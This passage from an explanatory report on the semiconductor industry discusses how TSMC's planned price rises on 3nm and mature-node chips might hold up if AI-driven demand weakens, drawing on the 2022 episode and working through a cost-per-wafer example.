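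The risk is therefore greatest around 2028, when several new 3nm factories are due to open. TSMC also expects its yearly 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which will let more phone makers leave 3nm. The shortage could then end even if AI spending does not fall, and customers would no longer have a reason to order more than they need.

TSMC can build more slowly if it notices a drop in demand early enough. Wei said in July that the schedule for its latest Arizona expansion would depend on the market. But a nearly finished factory costs money even if it has no orders.

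### Which price rises would survive?

The increases reported for January 2027 are likely to go ahead even if AI spending weakens during the winter. According to Nikkei, TSMC had agreed them with its customers by July, and its factories abroad will stay expensive whatever happens to demand. Nikkei also reported in May 2022 that TSMC planned a single-digit price rise for January 2023, and Taiwanese newspapers later reported that it went ahead even though customers were cutting their orders by then.

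If demand fell, TSMC would first lose the income from its premium on orders beyond a customer's forecast. This would happen even if TSMC didn't withdraw the premium, because customers with falling sales have no reason to order extra wafers.

Price rises on mature nodes are also vulnerable to a fall in AI demand. Wei said in July that the only mature chips in short supply were those connected with AI, such as power management chips and some sensors. By September, DIGITIMES' sources described TSMC's older factories as full, with AI data centres driving many of the orders. If those orders shrink, customers can turn to UMC, SMIC and other foundries for mature chips, but they can't do that for 3nm.

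A large 3nm increase in late 2026 would be harder to reverse. If TSMC did charge some customers 15% more because wafers were scarce, those customers would probably have to wait until the mid-2027 talks on 2028 prices to ask for a reduction. TSMC might then discount large orders without changing the list price, so outsiders would hear little about it. TSMC has been firm with customers before. In July 2022, DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia wanted fewer 5nm wafers and that TSMC would agree only to delay delivery.

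Even if TSMC kept the higher price, a slump in demand would offset some of the gain. Suppose a 3nm wafer costs $6,800 to make and 60% of that is the fixed cost of machines and buildings. If TSMC made 20% fewer wafers, it would spread the same fixed cost over fewer of them, and the cost per wafer would rise by $1,020. That is about a third of the $3,000 that a 15% price increase adds to a $20,000 wafer.
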